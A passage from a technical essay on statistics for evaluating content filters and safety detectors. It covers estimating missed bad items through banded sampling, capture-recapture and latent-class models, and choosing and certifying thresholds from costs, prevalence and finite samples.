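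Collecting 300 bad items by random sampling requires reading about 6,000 outputs when 5% are bad, 300,000 when 0.1% are bad, and 30 million when one in 100,000 is bad. An article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, gives an example where the sample contains so few relevant documents that an observed sensitivity of 75% has a confidence interval of 35% to 97%. Its author estimates that a useful interval would require between 9,500 and 38,000 documents.

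Small random samples also tend to give estimates that are much too low or much too high. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) shows this for rare false alarms, and the same arithmetic applies to misses. If a sample is expected to contain one error on average, there is a 37% chance that it contains none, which makes the estimate zero, and a 26% chance that it contains two or more, which makes the estimate at least twice the true figure.

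*The Verification Tax* (2026) is about calibration, meaning whether a model that claims 90% confidence is right 90% of the time. If auditors want a tolerance proportional to the model's error rate, halving the error rate at least quadruples the number of labels they need. By comparison, halving the prevalence only doubles the number of labels needed to measure sensitivity at a fixed precision.

### Sampling by score band

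Reviewers who read accepted items at random waste most of their effort on items that are almost certainly good. A developer with scores for the accepted items can group them into bands by score, read a larger fraction of the suspicious bands, and then weight each band's results by the number of items in it.

In the example below, the 100 misses are spread unevenly over three bands of the accepted pile. Readers check 1,000 outputs in total, and the last three columns show what they might find.

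| Score band | Outputs | Bad | Read | Bad found | Each stands for | Estimated bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 500 | 60 | 250 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Middle | 1,625 | 30 | 350 | 6 | 4.6 | 28 |
| Lowest | 7,000 | 10 | 400 | 1 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Total | 9,125 | 100 | 1,000 | 37 | | about 105 |

Without the weights, the 37 bad outputs in 1,000 would give a contamination estimate of 3.7%, over three times the true level. With the weights, the estimate is 105 misses, so the detector caught an estimated 400 of 505 bad outputs, a sensitivity of 79%. The standard error of the banded estimate (its typical distance from the truth over many repetitions) would be about 18 misses. A plain random sample of 1,000 would have a standard error of about 28 misses, and would need about 2,100 outputs to match the banded design.

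The lowest band accounts for about half of the remaining uncertainty but only a tenth of the misses. The total would have been 88 if readers had found no bad outputs there, and 123 if they had found two. The developer can't skip this band to save money, because its bad outputs are the ones the detector scored as harmless, and those are the most likely to reveal a blind spot.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested banded sampling designs on 1.7 million labelled online comments. Their detector, a ten-word keyword filter, classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. They tried to estimate the share of toxic comments among those the filter accepted, to within 20% of its true value. The best design needed up to half as many labels as random sampling, but the worst did not reduce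 the number needed.

They recommend bands with equal numbers of items, and a small pilot sample in each band to decide where to assign the remaining readers. With too many bands, the pilot samples take as much reading as the method saves. The scores came from a separately trained language model because the filter didn't produce any. A developer whose detector does produce scores may still want a separate model, since it may flag items that the detector passes. A poor scoring model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people still supply every label.

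*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a larger gain from a similar design. The design was used to estimate a classifier's sensitivity, meaning the share of paragraphs about wages that it found. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands cut the variability of the estimate from 0.034 to 0.014, measured across 1,000 repetitions.

Dobi and colleagues make each item's chance of selection proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, without dividing items into bands. They then weight each sampled item by the inverse of that chance. At a fixed labelling budget, this method raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by 6 to 11 times. In a simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but giving the score more influence eventually widened the interval. Raising the score to the fourth power made it 2.9 times wider than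 with the plain score, because an occasional low-scoring item then carried a very large weight.

A pilot can also show whether to spend more of the reading on finding misses or false alarms. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes audits of labels that a language model gave to LinkedIn records. The pilot of the first 350 records had 62 misses and 8 false alarms, so the recommended next round focused on unflagged records. With an added rule about location, the same pilot had 28 misses and 12 false alarms, and the recommended next round covered both flagged and unflagged records.

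### Planted bad items

If natural bad items are too rare to find, a developer can write some, or have a model generate them, and mix them into the pool. Their labels are known in advance, so planting 300 takes far less work than reading 300,000 outputs to find 300 natural ones at 0.1% prevalence. Planting also tests the whole process, including any people who review what the detector flags.

However, this measures the detector's sensitivity to planted items. Suppose half of the natural bad outputs are blunt and half are oblique, and the detector catches 95% of the blunt ones and 65% of the oblique ones. Its sensitivity to natural bad outputs is 80%. People asked to write bad outputs tend to produce blunt ones, and if 90% of the planted items are blunt, the measured sensitivity is 92%. In the running example, the developer would expect 40 misses and get 100. The overestimate can be larger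 when the same model generated both the planted items and the detector's training data, because the detector has learned patterns specific to that model's writing as well as the property it is meant to detect.

Sensitivity measured on planted bad items can also be too low if the people who write them try to evade the detector. The developer could reweight the results to match the natural mix of blunt and oblique bad outputs, but estimating that mix takes a sample of natural bad outputs, which planting was meant to avoid. Even a small sample is a useful check. If natural bad outputs found in the accepted pile look nothing like the planted ones, or if the detector gives the natural ones much lower scores, the sensitivity measured on planted items is probably too high. A poor result on blunt planted items is easier to interpret, because a detector that misses those has a problem whatever the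 natural mix is.

### Estimating misses from two detectors

*Capture-recapture*, a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake, can estimate how many bad outputs two detectors have both missed. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. To apply the method to detectors, people read everything that either detector flagged and discard the false alarms, but they don't read the outputs that both detectors accepted.

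Say detector A catches n₁ bad outputs, detector B catches n₂, and m are in both sets. If A's chance of catching a bad output doesn't depend on whether B caught it, then A's sensitivity is m/n₂. The total number of bad outputs is therefore

N = n₁n₂/m

In the running example, each detector catches 400 bad outputs. If their misses are independent, 320 of these are caught by both, and the formula gives 400 × 400 / 320 = 500, the correct total number of bad outputs.

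In the earlier case, where 50 bad outputs are in a language that neither detector handles, each detector still catches 400, but the overlap rises to about 356 and the formula gives a total of 450. That total leaves out the 50 outputs in the unhandled language. The developer would believe that about 6 bad outputs had escaped both detectors, when the true number is 56. Shared blind spots increase the overlap between two detectors' catches, which makes the search appear more complete.

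A model checking its own work is an especially doubtful second detector. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge their own answers to questions about medical images, across 30 combinations of model and dataset. The odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. A checker that approves nearly everything could produce a similar figure even if it shared no particular blind spot with the answerer, so the result isn't direct evidence of correlated misses. Either way, passing such a check is weak evidence that an answer is right.

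Capture-recapture still needs people to confirm the flagged items, but *latent-class models* need no labels. They assume each item's true status is unknown and estimate the error rates that best explain how often the detectors agree and disagree. Two detectors on one pool don't provide enough information for this, because their verdicts form a two-by-two table with only three independent proportions, and there are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence).

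In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that adding a second pool with a different prevalence solves this. The two tables give six proportions, and the second pool adds only one unknown, its own prevalence, for a total of six. The method assumes that each detector has the same sensitivity and specificity in both pools, and that the detectors err independently, both among bad items and among good ones. Estimating the six unknowns uses all six proportions, so the data can't test either assumption.

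The method can fail completely when detectors miss the same bad outputs. Suppose two detectors each have a true sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, but the same tenth of the bad outputs is hard for both. Each detector flags those outputs only 5% of the time, independently, which is also the rate at which it flags good outputs. The model therefore can't distinguish them from good outputs and counts them as good. In a pool of 10,000 outputs with 5% prevalence, it estimates prevalence at 4.5% and each detector's sensitivity at 88%. These estimates imply about 52 misses per detector, when the true number is 100. Because the model fits the data perfectly, collecting more verdicts would narrow the uncertainty around these estimates without correcting them.

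A third detector adds enough information to drop the second pool or to allow for some correlation between detectors. It can't reveal bad items that all three detectors treat as good. Only labels from another source can, so even a few hundred careful readings of accepted items are worth having alongside these methods.

### Errors in the labels

Human labelers also make mistakes, and in an accepted pile, labeling good outputs as bad can distort the estimate more than overlooking bad ones, even if it happens at a lower rate. Suppose a reader overlooks 20% of bad outputs and labels 1% of good ones as bad. In 1,000 accepted outputs from the running example, the reader would label as bad about 9 of the 11 bad outputs and about 10 good ones. The estimated number of misses in the whole accepted pile would rise from 100 to 170, and the detector's sensitivity would appear to be 70% instead of 80%.

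Having a second person recheck the 19 or so outputs that the first reader called bad takes little work and removes most of those wrongly labeled. It doesn't find the bad outputs that the first reader overlooked, so the estimate then falls to about 80 misses, for a sensitivity of 83%. Finding these requires a second reading of outputs that the first reader called good, preferably chosen by score band.

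Errors in reviewing flagged items create misses that a sample of unflagged items cannot detect. If people review the detector's 400 correct flags and wrongly clear 40 of them, 140 bad outputs are accepted instead of 100. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for ACEDS by Douglas Forrest, shows this effect with an invented collection of five million documents, of which reviewers read one million and mark 250,000 as relevant. Sampling only the unread documents gives an estimate that the process found 76% of the relevant ones. Sampling the documents they read as well, including those they marked irrelevant, lowers the estimate to 37%.

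Forrest advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, and he chose the numbers. But a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave found a gap almost as large. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that a 24-person team reviewed 45,004 documents from an opioid archive with software that learned from their decisions. A sample of the documents the software discarded contained nothing relevant, which implied a sensitivity of 100%. An expert who read a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the team had classified it, estimated it at 64%. Much of the difference came from relevant documents reviewers opened and marked irrelevant.

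The 64% depends on the expert's own labels, which were also subject to change. Relativity reports that the AI review tool it sells helped him reassess documents he had first marked as not relevant.

Readers who know that a detector accepted an item may be quicker to call it good. Mixing flagged and accepted items and hiding the verdicts removes this influence, but readers can still miss the same errors as the detector. For example, a detector and a non-chemist may miss a subtle error in a chemical procedure for the same reason, and the measured sensitivity will then be too high. Readers are less likely to make the same mistakes as the detector if they have something it lacked, such as specialist training or the chance to run the code.

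## Setting the threshold from costs and prevalence

A developer who has measured a detector's error rates at several thresholds can choose a threshold based on how much harm each kind of error does. Let L_miss be the loss from accepting one bad item and L_drop the loss from rejecting one good item.

The losses from false alarms and misses often fall on different people. A developer who rejects a good model output pays to generate another, while the user may bear most of the harm from a bad output that gets through. Whoever sets the threshold immediately sees false alarms shrink the dataset, which gives them a reason to set it too high unless someone also quantifies the misses.

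Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis (2026), in *Learning to Pay Attention*, list these losses for a detector that flags survey respondents who answer carelessly. A miss costs the researcher statistical power and can create spurious correlations, while a false alarm wastes a recruitment fee and shrinks the sample. Weighting each loss by how often it occurs gives the expected loss per item:

π(1 − Se)L_miss + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)L_drop

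They compare this with adding trick questions to catch careless respondents, which takes up everyone's time. They also warn that their detector flags incoherent answers, some of which come from people with sincere minority views. If the false alarms all come from one group, losing those answers may do more damage than losing the same number at random, and a single figure for L_drop doesn't account for that difference.

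The losses don't have to be in money, because only their ratio affects the threshold, but they must all be measured from the same starting point. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) criticises the cost table published with a dataset of German loan applicants, which doesn't do this. The table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer (profit the bank never made), 5 to lending to a bad one (money it lost) and 0 otherwise. If the bank lends to one good and one bad customer and refuses one of each, it ends up 4 worse off. If it lends to four good customers who all repay, it ends up 4 better off. The difference is 8, but the table gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6.

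This mistake invalidates comparisons between different pools of customers, but it doesn't change which customers the bank should refuse, because refusing a good customer still costs the bank exactly 1 more than lending to one. Double counting does change the decision, because a developer who records both a benefit of 1 for accepting a good output and a cost of 1 for rejecting one has doubled L_drop.

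### The threshold for a calibrated score

Suppose the detector's score is calibrated, so that 2% of the items scored 0.02 are bad. Accepting an item with probability p of being bad has an expected loss of pL_miss. Rejecting it has an expected loss of (1 − p)L_drop. Rejection is better when the first is larger, which rearranges to

p > L_drop / (L_drop + L_miss)

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as losing a good output, the developer should reject any output whose probability of being bad is above 1/51, or about 2%. That includes an output that is 97% likely to be good. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank declining a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

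*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that losses can also differ from item to item, which gives each item its own threshold. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs its full amount, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it, and refusing a payment gains $20 if it was fraudulent and costs $20 if it wasn't. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. A developer could similarly use a lower threshold for outputs that contain runnable code than for poems.

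Many detectors give scores that are not calibrated. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, note that for a single decision the score only has to put each item on the correct side of the threshold. It doesn't matter if only 60% of items scored 0.9 are bad, since the developer rejects them either way. Calibration alone isn't enough, though. A detector that gave every output in the running example a score of 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated, but the rule would reject the whole pool.

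A threshold as low as 2% is hard to check. Among 500 labelled outputs scored close to 0.02, a developer would expect about 10 bad ones, and finding 10 gives a 95% interval for the true rate of roughly 1% to 3.6%. If the score ranks items well but its probabilities are wrong, the developer can skip the formula, calculate the total loss at each candidate threshold on a labelled sample, and choose the threshold with the lowest loss. Elkan recommends a version of this for naive Bayes classifiers, whose probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1.

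### Comparing two settings

In the running example, the looser setting has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the stricter one has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. In the table, each lost good output counts as 1 and each miss counts as 50.

| Pool of 10,000 | Setting | Bad accepted | Good lost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% bad | Looser | 100 | 475 | 5,475 |
| 5% bad | Stricter | 25 | 1,900 | 3,150 |
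| 1% bad | Looser | 20 | 495 | 1,495 |
| 1% bad | Stricter | 5 | 1,980 | 2,230 |

The stricter setting is better at 5% prevalence and worse at 1%. The difference comes from the roughly 1,500 outputs that only the stricter setting rejects. In the first pool, 75 of them are bad, or 5%, which is above the 2% threshold, so the developer should reject them. In the second pool, only 15 are bad, or 1%, which is below the threshold, so the developer should keep them.

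The break-even prevalence is 1/51, the same as the threshold for a single item. The two match only because moving to the stricter setting raises sensitivity and lowers specificity by the same amount, 15 percentage points. If specificity fell by 30 points instead, the break-even prevalence would be about 3.8%.

At some prevalences, neither setting is worth using. Below about 0.12%, even the outputs flagged at the looser setting are less than 2% bad, and the developer would lose less by accepting everything. Above about 24%, the outputs that pass the stricter setting are more than 2% bad, and the developer would do best to discard the entire pool. In the version of the example with 30% bad outputs, screening at the stricter setting leaves residual contamination of 2.6%, which is too high when a miss does 50 times as much harm as losing a good output.

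### Adjusting scores for a new prevalence

Developers often train detectors on sets with as many bad items as good ones, since a set with few bad items teaches the detector little about them. A score calibrated on such a set is far too high for a pool in which 5% of items are bad. If the prevalence was π₁ where the score was calibrated and is π₂ in the new pool, the correction multiplies the odds:

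new odds = old odds × [π₂/(1 − π₂)] / [π₁/(1 − π₁)]

If a detector is calibrated on a balanced set, a score of 0.5 means the odds that an item is bad are 1 to 1. In a pool where 5% of items are bad, the same score means odds of 1 to 19, or a 5% chance.

The developer can convert the threshold once instead of converting every score. The table shows which threshold to use on the original score so that the detector rejects every item with more than a 1-in-51 chance of being bad.

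| Prevalence in the new pool | Threshold on a score calibrated at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.66 |
| 5% | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.04 |

The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives a formula that would set the threshold for the 5% pool at 0.95 if both errors had equal losses. The default of 0.5 would be too low for a developer who considers both errors equally bad, but too high for one who considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

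Elkan's proof of the correction assumes that good and bad items each look the same in both pools and only their proportions change. Flores and colleagues consider this reasonable in much of medicine, where a disease produces similar signs however many people have it. It is less reasonable for attacks on a language model. If people discover a new kind of jailbreak, prevalence rises because of attacks that weren't in the detector's training data, and multiplying the odds can't correct their scores.

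### When prevalence is uncertain

At any fixed setting, the expected loss is a linear function of prevalence. *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* (Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro, 2007) shows this in a more general form. Averaging the loss over the possible prevalences therefore gives the loss at the mean prevalence, so a developer who wants the lowest expected loss needs only that mean. If 1% and 5% are equally likely, the mean is 3%, which is above 1/51, so the stricter setting is better. It remains better as long as the chance of 5% is at least about 24%.

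The mean prevalence can be well above a typical value. When experts can only bound the prevalence, Flores and colleagues spread the uncertainty evenly over its log odds, so a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 has its midpoint near 1 in 1,000. The mean over that range is about 1 in 465, because the high values contribute most of it. With a cost ratio of 50, screening at the looser setting is worthwhile at 1 in 465 but not at 1 in 1,000, so a developer who used the midpoint would wrongly decide not to screen.

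Knowing the mean prevalence isn't enough when there is a hard limit on contamination. If a customer will refuse any dataset that is more than 1% bad, the looser setting meets the limit as long as prevalence is below about 4.6%, so the developer needs to know the probability that prevalence exceeds 4.6%. If prevalence is certain to be 3%, residual contamination is 0.65% and the dataset passes. If prevalence is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the mean is still 3% but the dataset fails half the time.

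Reading 1,000 random outputs and finding 50 bad ones gave an interval for prevalence of 3.7% to 6.5%. The whole interval is above 2%, so at a cost ratio of 50 the developer can choose the stricter setting without labeling more outputs. But the interval contains 4.6%, so the sample can't show whether the looser setting would satisfy the customer.

### Minimax regret

A developer who has no basis for saying how likely each prevalence is can choose the setting with the lowest worst-case loss, called the *minimax* choice. Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues find this too pessimistic, citing the example of a company planning a mail campaign. The worst case is that nobody wants the product, so a minimax classifier may select no one to contact.

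They propose minimising the worst *regret* instead. Regret is the loss from the chosen option minus the loss from the best option for the true prevalence. Suppose the developer knows only that prevalence is 1% or 5% and must choose between the two settings. If prevalence is 5%, the looser setting loses 2,325 more than the stricter one over 10,000 outputs, a regret of 0.23 per output. If prevalence is 1%, the stricter setting has a regret of 0.07 per output. The stricter setting has the lower maximum regret, so the developer should choose it.

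Minimax would give the same choice here, but it can give a different one from minimax regret. If a miss is only 25 times as bad as losing a good output, the worst losses are 2,975 for the looser setting and 2,525 for the stricter one, both at 5% prevalence, so minimax still selects the stricter setting. But the maximum regret is now about 0.05 per item for the looser setting and 0.11 for the stricter one, so minimax regret selects the looser setting.

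Both methods ignore evidence about which prevalence is more likely. At the original ratio of 50, a developer who thought there was only a 10% chance that prevalence was 5% would expect to lose less at the looser setting, even though that setting's maximum regret is three times as high. Minimax regret is most useful when the developer can't justify a probability for each prevalence and a bad choice would be hard to reverse.

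### Fixing one error rate

A developer who doesn't want to state costs can cap one error rate and minimize the other. Neyman and Pearson developed this approach for hypothesis tests around 1930. Their main result is that the best test applies a cut-off to the ratio of the evidence's likelihoods under the two hypotheses. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) restates this result for classifiers. If a detector's score ranks items by that ratio, the cost rule and the Neyman-Pearson rule therefore pick points on the same ROC curve.

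The important choice is which error rate to limit. Developers commonly fix the false-alarm rate, often at 1% or 5%, because it is easier to measure, and accept whatever miss rate results. In the running example, a 5% false-alarm rate comes with a 20% miss rate. If attackers learned to write bad outputs that score more like good ones, the miss rate could rise to 50% while the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, because the false-alarm rate depends only on good outputs.

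*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) shows that limiting one error rate can leave the other large, using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will miss about 95% of the bad items that it can hardly tell from good ones. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes the equivalent problem in hypothesis tests and notes that statisticians usually handle it by considering only alternatives at least a minimum distance from the null hypothesis.

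The 5% convention works better in experiments because an experimenter can collect more data. *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels* (2013) gives the example of a test that has to distinguish a mean of −1 from a mean of 1 when individual measurements have a standard deviation of 3. The experimenter needs about 20 measurements to keep false rejections at 5% and false acceptances at 10%. With only 5 measurements, keeping false rejections at 5% would raise false acceptances to about 56%. A developer screening one output with one detector usually can't take more measurements, so they have to limit the rate of whichever error matters more.

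For most safety uses, that means limiting the miss rate, and a 5% limit gives the stricter setting. Meeting the limit on a labelled sample doesn't guarantee meeting it in the whole pool. Even if the whole pool meets it, the limit applies only to the share of bad items that get through, so residual contamination still rises with prevalence. The limit also doesn't reflect how much good material is discarded to meet it. At 1% prevalence, moving from the looser to the stricter setting discards 99 good outputs for each extra bad one caught, compared with 19 at 5% prevalence.

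### Sending doubtful items to people

A developer can have people review the doubtful items instead of having the detector accept or reject every one. Chow worked out the best rule for this in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the simplest version, in which either kind of error costs 1, a review costs c, and an item goes to review if its probability of being bad is between c and 1 − c. If c is 0.2, for example, the detector decides alone only when it is more than 80% sure.

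With unequal losses and a review cost of L_review, a review is worthwhile if it costs less than both accepting and rejecting, which means that p lies between

L_review / L_miss and 1 − L_review / L_drop

This range contains values of p only if L_review is less than L_miss × L_drop / (L_miss + L_drop). With a miss at 50 and a good output at 1, the limit is 0.98, so a review must cost less than 0.98 times as much as losing a good output. The limit stays below 1 however costly a miss is. If a model can generate a replacement for a fraction of a cent, rejecting all doubtful outputs is therefore cheaper than paying someone to read them, however harmful a miss would be. Human review makes sense when good items are expensive or hard to replace, like answers in an evaluation or documents in a language with little written text.

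Suppose a review costs 0.6, so that the range is 1.2% to 40%. The two thresholds divide the running example into three groups.

| Group | Outputs | Bad | Share bad | Loss per item: accept / reject / review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both settings | 7,625 | 25 | 0.33% | 0.16 / 1.00 / 0.60 | Accept |
| Rejected only by the stricter | 1,500 | 75 | 5% | 2.50 / 0.95 / 0.60 | Review |
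| Rejected by both | 875 | 400 | 46% | 22.9 / 0.54 / 0.60 | Reject |

The total loss is 2,625, compared with 3,150 for the stricter setting without review. Misses stay at 25, and the reviewers restore 1,425 good outputs.

Chow's rule assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out. If they miss 20% of bad outputs, they accept 15 of the 75 in the middle group, which raises the loss from reviewing the group by 0.5, to 1.10 per item. The loss from rejecting it is 0.95 per item, so the developer should reject it. In this example, review is worthwhile only if reviewers miss less than about 14% of bad outputs.

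When the number of reviewers is fixed, the developer has to choose which items they read. Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis suggest showing an auditor the respondents with the highest risk scores, to protect sincere people with unusual views. That is sensible when wrongly excluding someone is the main worry. When misses are much more costly, it uses up reviews on items the developer would have been right to reject. The most valuable reviews are of items near the 2% threshold, where accepting and rejecting each have an expected cost of almost 1. Reviewing an item with a 46% chance of being bad saves only about 0.54, before subtracting the cost of the review.

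Uncertainty about prevalence can also put items in the doubtful group. *Classification Under Uncertainty* (2020) makes this argument about antibody tests early in a pandemic, when nobody knows how many people have had the disease. If prevalence might be 1% or 5%, an item that scores 0.4 on the detector calibrated on a balanced set should be accepted at 1% and rejected at 5%. Reading that item would settle its status, but reading a random sample of the pool might establish the prevalence and so decide all such items at once.

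### When nobody can state the cost of a harm

All of these calculations need a value for L_miss, and for rare, severe harms any value looks arbitrary. One expert might say that letting through a document with usable instructions for a biological weapon is a thousand times as bad as losing an ordinary document, and another might say a billion. Such harms also don't grow in proportion to the number of documents missed, since the first document that gives a model a dangerous ability may do nearly all the damage and the next hundred may add very little.

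Considering a range of costs doesn't help much. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) takes several possible sets of costs and looks for the classifier with the lowest worst-case total cost. If the experts disagree only about L_miss, the worst case always uses the highest estimate, so their other estimates don't affect the threshold.

The usual reply is that refusing to state a cost doesn't avoid choosing one, because every threshold implies a cost ratio. Solving the threshold formula for the ratio shows that a threshold of t on a calibrated score is optimal only if

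L_miss / L_drop = (1 − t) / t

A threshold of 0.5 implies that a miss is as bad as a lost good item, and a threshold of 0.9 implies that it is a ninth as bad. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) uses this idea to report an "equivalent" cost for a classifier whose designer never stated one.

If the score is uncalibrated, the developer can compare two neighbouring threshold settings. In the pool of 3.8 billion web documents, where one in 100,000 is dangerous, moving from the looser to the stricter setting would catch 5,700 more dangerous documents and discard 570 million more harmless ones, or about 100,000 harmless documents for each extra dangerous one caught. A developer who stays at the looser setting is acting as though keeping one dangerous document does less harm than losing 100,000 harmless ones.

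People can argue about a ratio like that in a way they can't about a threshold of 0.7. An engineer might say that the developer already has more web text than it can use, so losing 570 million documents matters very little. A biologist might say that a model learns as much from 1,900 dangerous documents as from 7,600, so catching the extra 5,700 achieves nothing. People can also compare ratios across filters. If the same developer will lose 100,000 harmless documents to catch one dangerous document with one filter, but refuses to lose 50 with another aimed at the same harm, at least one threshold is probably wrong.

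The reply is weaker because the implied ratio isn't always someone's considered judgement. A developer may have copied a default or chosen the threshold to fit the reviewers' working hours. Calculating the ratio also requires the prevalence, which is hardest to measure for the rarest harms. If somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in a million documents is dangerous, the ratio in the example could be anywhere from 10,000 to a million. That range is too wide to help choose between two nearby thresholds, but it rules out a default of 0.5 on a calibrated score, which implies that missing a dangerous document is only as bad as wrongly flagging an ordinary one.

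## Guaranteeing an error limit from a finite sample

A customer who refuses any dataset that is more than 1% bad wants evidence that this particular dataset meets the limit. The developer can't read all of it, and a small sample can look clean by luck. The developer can still use a sample to claim that residual contamination is at most α, using a method that is wrong at most a fraction δ of the time. With α at 1% and δ at 5%, the developer claims at most 1% contamination with 95% confidence.

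The simplest case is a threshold that the developer fixed before anyone labelled anything. People read n randomly chosen accepted items and find k bad ones. The developer then works out how likely they would be to find so few if contamination were exactly α:

P(k or fewer bad) = sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) αⁱ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. If this probability is at most δ, the threshold passes. The test is equivalent to calculating the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, the highest contamination rate at which finding so few bad items would still have a probability of at least δ, and checking that the bound is no higher than α.

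This is the calculation behind the 3/n rule when the sample has no bad items, and the exact number of labels needed is 299. The developer needs 473 labels if the sample has one bad item and 628 if it has two.

These sample sizes are minimums, and a dataset well within the limit can still fail. At the stricter setting of the running example, where 0.33% of accepted outputs are bad, a sample of 299 would contain no bad outputs, and so pass, only 37% of the time. A sample of 1,000 can contain up to four bad outputs and still pass, which would happen about 77% of the time. The developer also has to choose the sample size in advance. If someone reads 299 outputs, finds one bad and then reads on to 473, the dataset has had two chances to pass. If contamination is just above 1%, this raises the chance of wrongly passing the dataset from 5% to about 7.6%.

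### Searching over thresholds

Developers usually want the loosest threshold that meets the limit, because it keeps the most good material. To find it, they test several thresholds, and each test adds another chance that an unacceptable threshold passes by luck. Suppose 20 thresholds all leave slightly more than 1% contamination. If the developer tested each on its own sample, at least one would pass with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In practice, developers test all 20 on the same labelled sample, and neighbouring thresholds tend to pass or fail together because they accept mostly the same items. This makes the chance of a wrong pass lower than 64%, but it can still be well above 5%.

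Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested a threshold chosen with no margin for chance. A language-model judge chose the better of two summaries, but gave a verdict only when its confidence exceeded the threshold. A verdict was wrong, and so a bad item, if it disagreed with the majority of human annotators. The researchers picked the lowest threshold at which fewer than 10% of verdicts were wrong on 500 labelled comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the error rate on new comparisons stayed within 10% in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Choosing a threshold with no margin therefore makes exceeding the limit about as likely as not.

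In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tuned thresholds in the same way, using scores that measure how much a model's answers vary. For one model answering biomedical questions, the error rate on new questions stayed well above the strictest targets. The model gave some wrong answers with complete consistency, so no threshold on such a score could separate them from right ones. Part of the gap may arise because they count a system that accepts nothing as having its full unscreened error rate.

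The crudest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each must pass at 0.25% instead of 5%, and an error-free sample needs 597 accepted items instead of 299. With 1,000 thresholds, it needs 986.

### Fixed-sequence testing

A better remedy uses the fact that strict thresholds are usually safer than loose ones. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the search as a series of hypothesis tests, one for each threshold. Each hypothesis is that contamination exceeds α, and rejecting it certifies the threshold. The p-value is the binomial probability above, calculated from the sampled items that the threshold accepts.

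In *fixed-sequence testing*, the developer orders the thresholds before looking at the calibration sample, normally from strictest to loosest. They test each threshold in turn at the full 5% and stop at the first failure. Every threshold that passed is certified, so the developer uses the loosest of them.

The table applies this to a calibration sample of 2,000 outputs from the running example, with a 1% error limit. Threshold A is stricter than threshold E.

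| Threshold | Sampled outputs accepted | Bad among them | Share bad | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,525 | 5 | 0.33% | 0.002 |
| B | 1,600 | 8 | 0.50% | 0.022 |
| C | 1,640 | 10 | 0.61% | 0.064 |
| D | 1,710 | 10 | 0.58% | 0.046 |
| E | 1,825 | 20 | 1.1% | 0.71 |

A and B pass and C fails, so the developer uses B. D would have passed if the developer had chosen it in advance and tested nothing else, but testing it after C has failed would add another chance of passing a threshold by luck. With a Bonferroni correction for five thresholds, each would need a p-value of 0.01 or less, and only A would pass.

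No correction is needed because the developer can't certify any threshold that truly leaves more than 1% contamination unless the first such threshold in the list passes its test. That threshold passes at most 5% of the time, so the whole search certifies an unacceptable threshold at most 5% of the time, whether the list has five thresholds or 1,000.

The argument works for any order the developer chooses without looking at the labels. A poor order only makes the search stop early. Starting with a very strict threshold can also do this, because at a 1% limit a threshold that accepts fewer than 299 of the sampled outputs fails even if every output it accepts is good. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe starting from several places in the list. The developer then divides δ among the starting points, so with two starting points each test has to pass at 2.5%.

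### Conformal risk control

If the developer wants to limit the miss rate (one minus sensitivity) instead of residual contamination, a simpler method is available. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give each labelled item a loss between 0 and some maximum B, and choose the loosest threshold at which

[n/(n + 1)] × (average loss) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term allows for one new item with the worst possible loss. If the new item comes from the same pool as the n labelled ones, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at a given threshold is their average. A developer who knew all n + 1 losses could pick the loosest threshold that kept this average within α. Assuming the worst about the new item leads to the same threshold or a stricter one. A stricter threshold is guaranteed to keep the new item's expected loss within α only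 if it can never increase that item's loss, that is, if the loss is *monotone*.

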